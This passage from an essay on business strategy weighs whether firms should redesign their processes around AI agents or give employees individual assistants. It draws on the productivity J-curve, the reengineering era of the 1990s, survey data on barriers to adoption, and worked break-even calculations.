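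Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson call this fall and rise the *productivity J-curve* in their 2021 paper of the same name. They estimate that American productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official figures showed, after counting the hidden investment that went with computers and software.

Nobody records what reorganising costs, so Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) infer it from stock market values. They use an earlier estimate that each dollar of computer equipment and software is associated with about $12 of a firm's market value. They attribute most of the other $11 to assets such as trained staff and better processes, and to installation costs. The estimate is imprecise, with a statistical range of about $4 to $20, and investors may also value those firms for reasons unrelated to computers. Still, it suggests that the price of the technology can be a small part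 of the total cost.

The J-curve is a poor defence of a struggling project, because the bank's first-year figures would have looked the same if the ten employees had designed a useless process. Not every hidden investment produces a J-curve. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the correction for research and development was close to zero. Firms have invested in it steadily for decades, so the hidden costs of new projects roughly cancel out the hidden benefits of old ones. A bank that rebuilt one process every year could have similarly flat figures, even if each redesign paid off.

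### What happened to reengineering

Managers have tried to speed up the reorganisation before. "Business process reengineering" became popular after Hammer argued in a 1990 article that companies were using computers to do old work faster when they should have asked whether the work was necessary.

His other main example is Ford, which employed more than 500 people in North America to pay suppliers. Clerks matched 14 items of data across the purchase order, the delivery record and the supplier's invoice, and spent most of their time on cases where the items didn't match. Managers expected new computer systems to cut the staff by about 20%. Ford instead asked suppliers to stop sending invoices. When goods arrived, a clerk checked them against the order in a database, and the computer matched three items and prepared the payment. Hammer reports that Ford needed 75% fewer people wherever it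 introduced the new process.

An assistant that helped clerks investigate mismatches would have sped up work that Ford turned out not to need. But removing that work meant that buyers and warehouse staff, not just the accounts department, had to work differently, and suppliers had to agree. A small company's suppliers might have been less willing.

Hammer called reengineering "an all-or-nothing proposition with an uncertain result", and some projects went badly. According to Knowledge Jump's *Business Process Re-engineering (BPR)*, the clothing company Levi Strauss began a company-wide project in 1992, scaled it back six years later and admitted it had been a mistake. A more favourable retrospective in strategy+business credits process redesign with remarkable results, especially in companies where departments such as research, marketing and operations had been isolated from one another.

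*Reengineering the Corporation*, the 1993 book by Hammer and James Champy, gave an "unscientific estimate" that 50% to 70% of companies that tried reengineering did not get the dramatic results they intended. Hammer and Champy had not counted a sample of projects. Their estimate is the source of the common claim that 70% of reengineering projects failed, but Hammer later objected to people treating it as a fixed failure rate.

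The estimate also rests on a strict definition of failure. A company that aimed to cut a department's costs by 75% and managed 40% would count as a failure, even though its cut would be twice what Ford originally planned. The estimate is a good reason to expect disappointment, but a firm can't use it as the probability that its own redesign will lose money.

### How far the factory comparison holds

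Reorganising a digital process should be faster and less risky than reorganising a factory was in the 1920s, because no walls have to be moved. A bank can have the contract drafted while the name checks are still running, and go back to the old order the next day if that causes trouble. It can also send a tenth of its files through the new process and compare the results, whereas a factory owner would have needed a second building.

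Other parts of a process have not become easier to change. Better software does not give an analyst a compliance officer's powers, release the bank from a supplier's limits on data access, or remove a legal requirement for human review. The bank has to negotiate some of these changes and can't make others at all. The factory comparison also leaves out the work of checking, because agents can pass plausible but wrong work to the next step, which electric motors did not do.

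Comparing AI with electricity also introduces selection bias, because people choose electricity for its success. Firms have presumably also reorganised around technologies that disappointed them, but people compare AI with those less often.

The comparison with factory electrification doesn't really support central systems, though some people use it to argue for them, because the gains came with many small motors. But the owner decided where the machines went, and a worker with a better motor could not have rearranged the floor alone. One possible lesson is that tools for individuals and a redesign from above can depend on each other.

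### What holds firms back now

Deloitte surveyed 501 American managers and executives between April and June 2026, all of whose organisations were at least piloting agents. Asked what prevented them from using agents more widely, 72% cited the lack of unified, accessible data, 70% difficulty trusting and governing agents, and 67% the cost and complexity of connecting agents to existing systems. Only about a fifth said their business processes were ready for agents, and even in organisations already using agents at scale, only 46% did.

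Yet 74% of respondents expected to rebuild at least half of their processes around agents within four years. That looks optimistic, since only one in five said they were prepared to redesign processes to run autonomously. Deloitte sells advice on such projects, but the respondents' doubts about their own readiness are probably sincere. Firms that have not tried agents are likely to be even less ready.

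Liability and security concerns stop some projects before cost becomes an issue. Rob Hornby, co-head of AlixPartners, told Peck that banks worry about hackers, and about having to pay if an agent uses a customer's account to buy something the customer didn't want. Companies that think they might be liable are stopping. This can be sensible, because the bank would bear the loss from a rogue agent, while any benefits would go to its customers and the agent's supplier.

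Another obstacle is resistance from staff. One employee compared helping to automate his work to building his own coffin. Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public lists such resistance as a limit on the company's growth.

The way firms approve spending also favours small projects. An AI architect at a healthcare company told Deloitte that redesign was too expensive because projects had to show a return within three to six months, so the company adds agents to its existing processes. If a project must pay for itself within six months, a firm that expects it to save $1 million a year can spend at most $500,000 on it, even if success is certain.

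Separate departmental budgets can have the same effect. Suppose a redesign costs $2 million and saves five departments $200,000 each per year for five years. The firm gains $3 million after costs, but no department would pay $2 million to save itself $1 million, so somebody above the departments has to approve the redesign. If each department buys its own assistants instead, it pays for them and keeps the savings.

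That person may be hard to persuade if the firm, like the one with the unexplained $10 million bill, can't say what its earlier AI spending achieved. Boards are also losing patience. A recruiter of chief executives told Peck that some companies were replacing 20% to 30% of their senior leaders for failing to make the change to AI. He earns money when companies replace executives, so the figure may not be typical. But a manager who fears for her job may prefer a visible transformation to a cheaper project that would do more good.

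### The case for individual tools

One argument for individual tools is that they are cheap and easy to cancel. Suppose an assistant costs $30 a month and an hour of an employee's time costs the firm $50. If the average employee saves 53 minutes a week, as the adoption tracker suggests, the saving over a 46-week working year is about 41 hours, worth roughly $2,000. The assistant costs $360 a year, so it pays for itself if the firm puts about 18% of the saved time to good use.

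Simple tools also need less expertise. Agrawal and colleagues revisit a study of nearly 87,000 American business sites in 2000. Advanced internet systems, such as those for managing customers or a firm's resources, were more common in big cities, where technical help was easier to find. Email and web browsing were, if anything, slightly more common elsewhere. The study measured adoption, not profit, but it suggests that firms without specialists can at least start with assistants.

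Individual assistants may not stay cheap or easy to cancel. Agents that work for hours can cost far more than a monthly subscription, and cancelling becomes harder once colleagues depend on a program that one analyst built with her AI assistant.

Employees may also discover uses that managers would not have thought of, and together they can try more uses, more quickly, than a central planning team could. OpenAI designed Codex for software development, but people now also use it to write documents, analyse data and coordinate communication. Johnston and colleagues found that Codex's weekly users increased more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, with the fastest growth among people who were not software developers.

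Employees mostly look for uses for AI within their own jobs. A clerk at Ford could have found a faster way to match invoices, but she couldn't have told suppliers to stop sending them. Some employees also hide the time they save, so the firm has to give them a reason to share what they've found. Somebody also has to notice when several people have found ways around the same unnecessary step. The firm can then learn what to redesign from how employees use individual tools.

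The strongest argument against reorganising today is that AI is improving too fast for large projects. The best agent's success rate on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year. A bank that designed a process around older models' weaknesses might have added checks and handoffs that newer models don't need. With an individual assistant, the supplier usually provides the new model and the employee carries on as before.

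However, much of a redesign doesn't depend on the model. Clean client records, agreed rules for exceptions and the removal of a redundant approval are still useful when the bank changes models. The parts most likely to become obsolete are instructions, checks and divisions of work that compensate for a particular model's mistakes. Whether the project is still worthwhile depends on how much these parts cost and how often the bank has to replace them.

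### When a redesign breaks even

Suppose a redesign costs $2 million. If it succeeds, it saves $1 million a year for five years, and if it fails, it saves nothing. It breaks even when

chance of success × yearly saving × years = cost

The required chance is therefore 2 / (1 × 5), or 40%. It rises quickly if the savings end sooner:

| Years the savings last | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|
| 5 | 40% |
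| 4 | 50% |
| 3 | 67% |
| 2 | 100% |

If better models made the whole redesign worthless after two years, even a successful redesign would only earn back its cost, so the bank should not start unless it was certain to succeed. If the bank only had to replace $500,000 worth of checks and instructions after two years, the chance of success it needs to break even would rise from 40% to 44%. The increase is small because the bank pays for the replacement only if the redesign has worked.

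Three other assumptions matter more:

- **The value of time.** Money saved in five years is worth less than money today. If the bank discounts future savings by 10% a year, it needs a 53% chance.
- **The alternative.** If assistants already save the bank $200,000 a year after costs, a successful redesign that replaces them adds only $800,000 a year. The required chance is then 50%.
- **Whether the bank can stop early.** Suppose the first $400,000 pays for a quick pilot that shows reliably whether the redesign will work. The bank spends the other $1.6 million only if it will, so a 12% chance is enough.

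A pilot therefore affects the decision more than any plausible error in the estimated savings would. Hammer thought companies could not reengineer in small, cautious steps, which would rule out pilots. But he describes Ford's results where it had introduced the new process, which suggests that Ford did not introduce it everywhere at once. A bank could pilot a redesign with one type of client, though it would learn less if the redesign saved money only once every department had joined, or if it chose unusually easy clients.

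### What waiting a year changes

Now suppose the chance of success is 50%, and the bank will replace the whole process in five years whatever happens. Waiting a year leaves only four years of savings.

| Decision | Expected gain after costs |
|---|---|
| Redesign now | $0.5 million |
| Wait a year, and nothing changes | $0 |
| Wait a year, and the cost falls to $1.5 million | $0.5 million |
| Wait a year, and the chance of success rises to 62.5% | $0.5 million |
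| Wait a year, and learn for certain whether it will work | $1 million |
| Start now with the $400,000 pilot | $1.3 million |

By waiting, the bank gives up a 50% chance of saving $1 million, an expected loss of $500,000. Better models could make up for that if they cut the project's cost by more than a quarter. They would help less if most of the cost came from negotiating new roles and cleaning up old records.

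Waiting is worth more if the bank learns something in the meantime, because it can then avoid a project that would have failed. It might watch a competitor's attempt or test each new model on old files. If it can learn the same thing from a quick pilot, it is better off running one now. Waiting makes more sense when the uncertainty is outside the bank's control, such as how regulators will interpret a new rule. Employees can still use assistants while the bank waits.

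The calculation changes if the savings last five years from whenever the redesign begins. Waiting then only postpones the gain, so even a modest improvement in cost or reliability makes waiting worthwhile. But a firm that applies this reasoning every year will never start, since next year's models will presumably be better too. It needs to decide in advance what result would be good enough to start, such as an agent that handles 90% of last year's files correctly at an acceptable cost.

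### Which conditions favour which approach

| Condition | Favours individual tools | Favours redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | Few cases, each different | Many similar cases |
| Handoffs | One person does most of the work | Cases wait between departments |
| Ease of checking | Only someone who knows the case can judge the result | Software or a quick look catches most errors |
| Cost of an error | High, and the error surfaces late | Low, or staff can reverse it quickly |
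| Stability of the process | Rules or products will soon change | The same work will continue for years |

The effect of volume is the easiest to calculate. To save $1 million a year, a bank that takes on 400 business clients a day, or about 100,000 a year, has to save about $10 per client. An investment firm that reviews six deals a year would have to save about $167,000 per deal. The firm's redesign might cost much less than $2 million, but that cost would still be spread over only a few deals.

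Some conditions can favour redesign while others favour individual tools. Onboarding has high volume and many handoffs, but identifying the wrong owner is an expensive mistake that is hard to spot. The bank could start by redesigning document collection, where a mistake usually means one unnecessary email, and leave ownership decisions to analysts with AI assistants. It could automate more of those decisions later if its checks proved reliable.

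The hospitals suggest that the choice also depends on whether the firm can find people able to do the work. A bank with its own engineers may reasonably start a redesign that a smaller competitor should avoid, even if their processes are identical. The competitor might do better to give its staff assistants, remove an approval it doesn't need, and buy a finished system once others have made it work.
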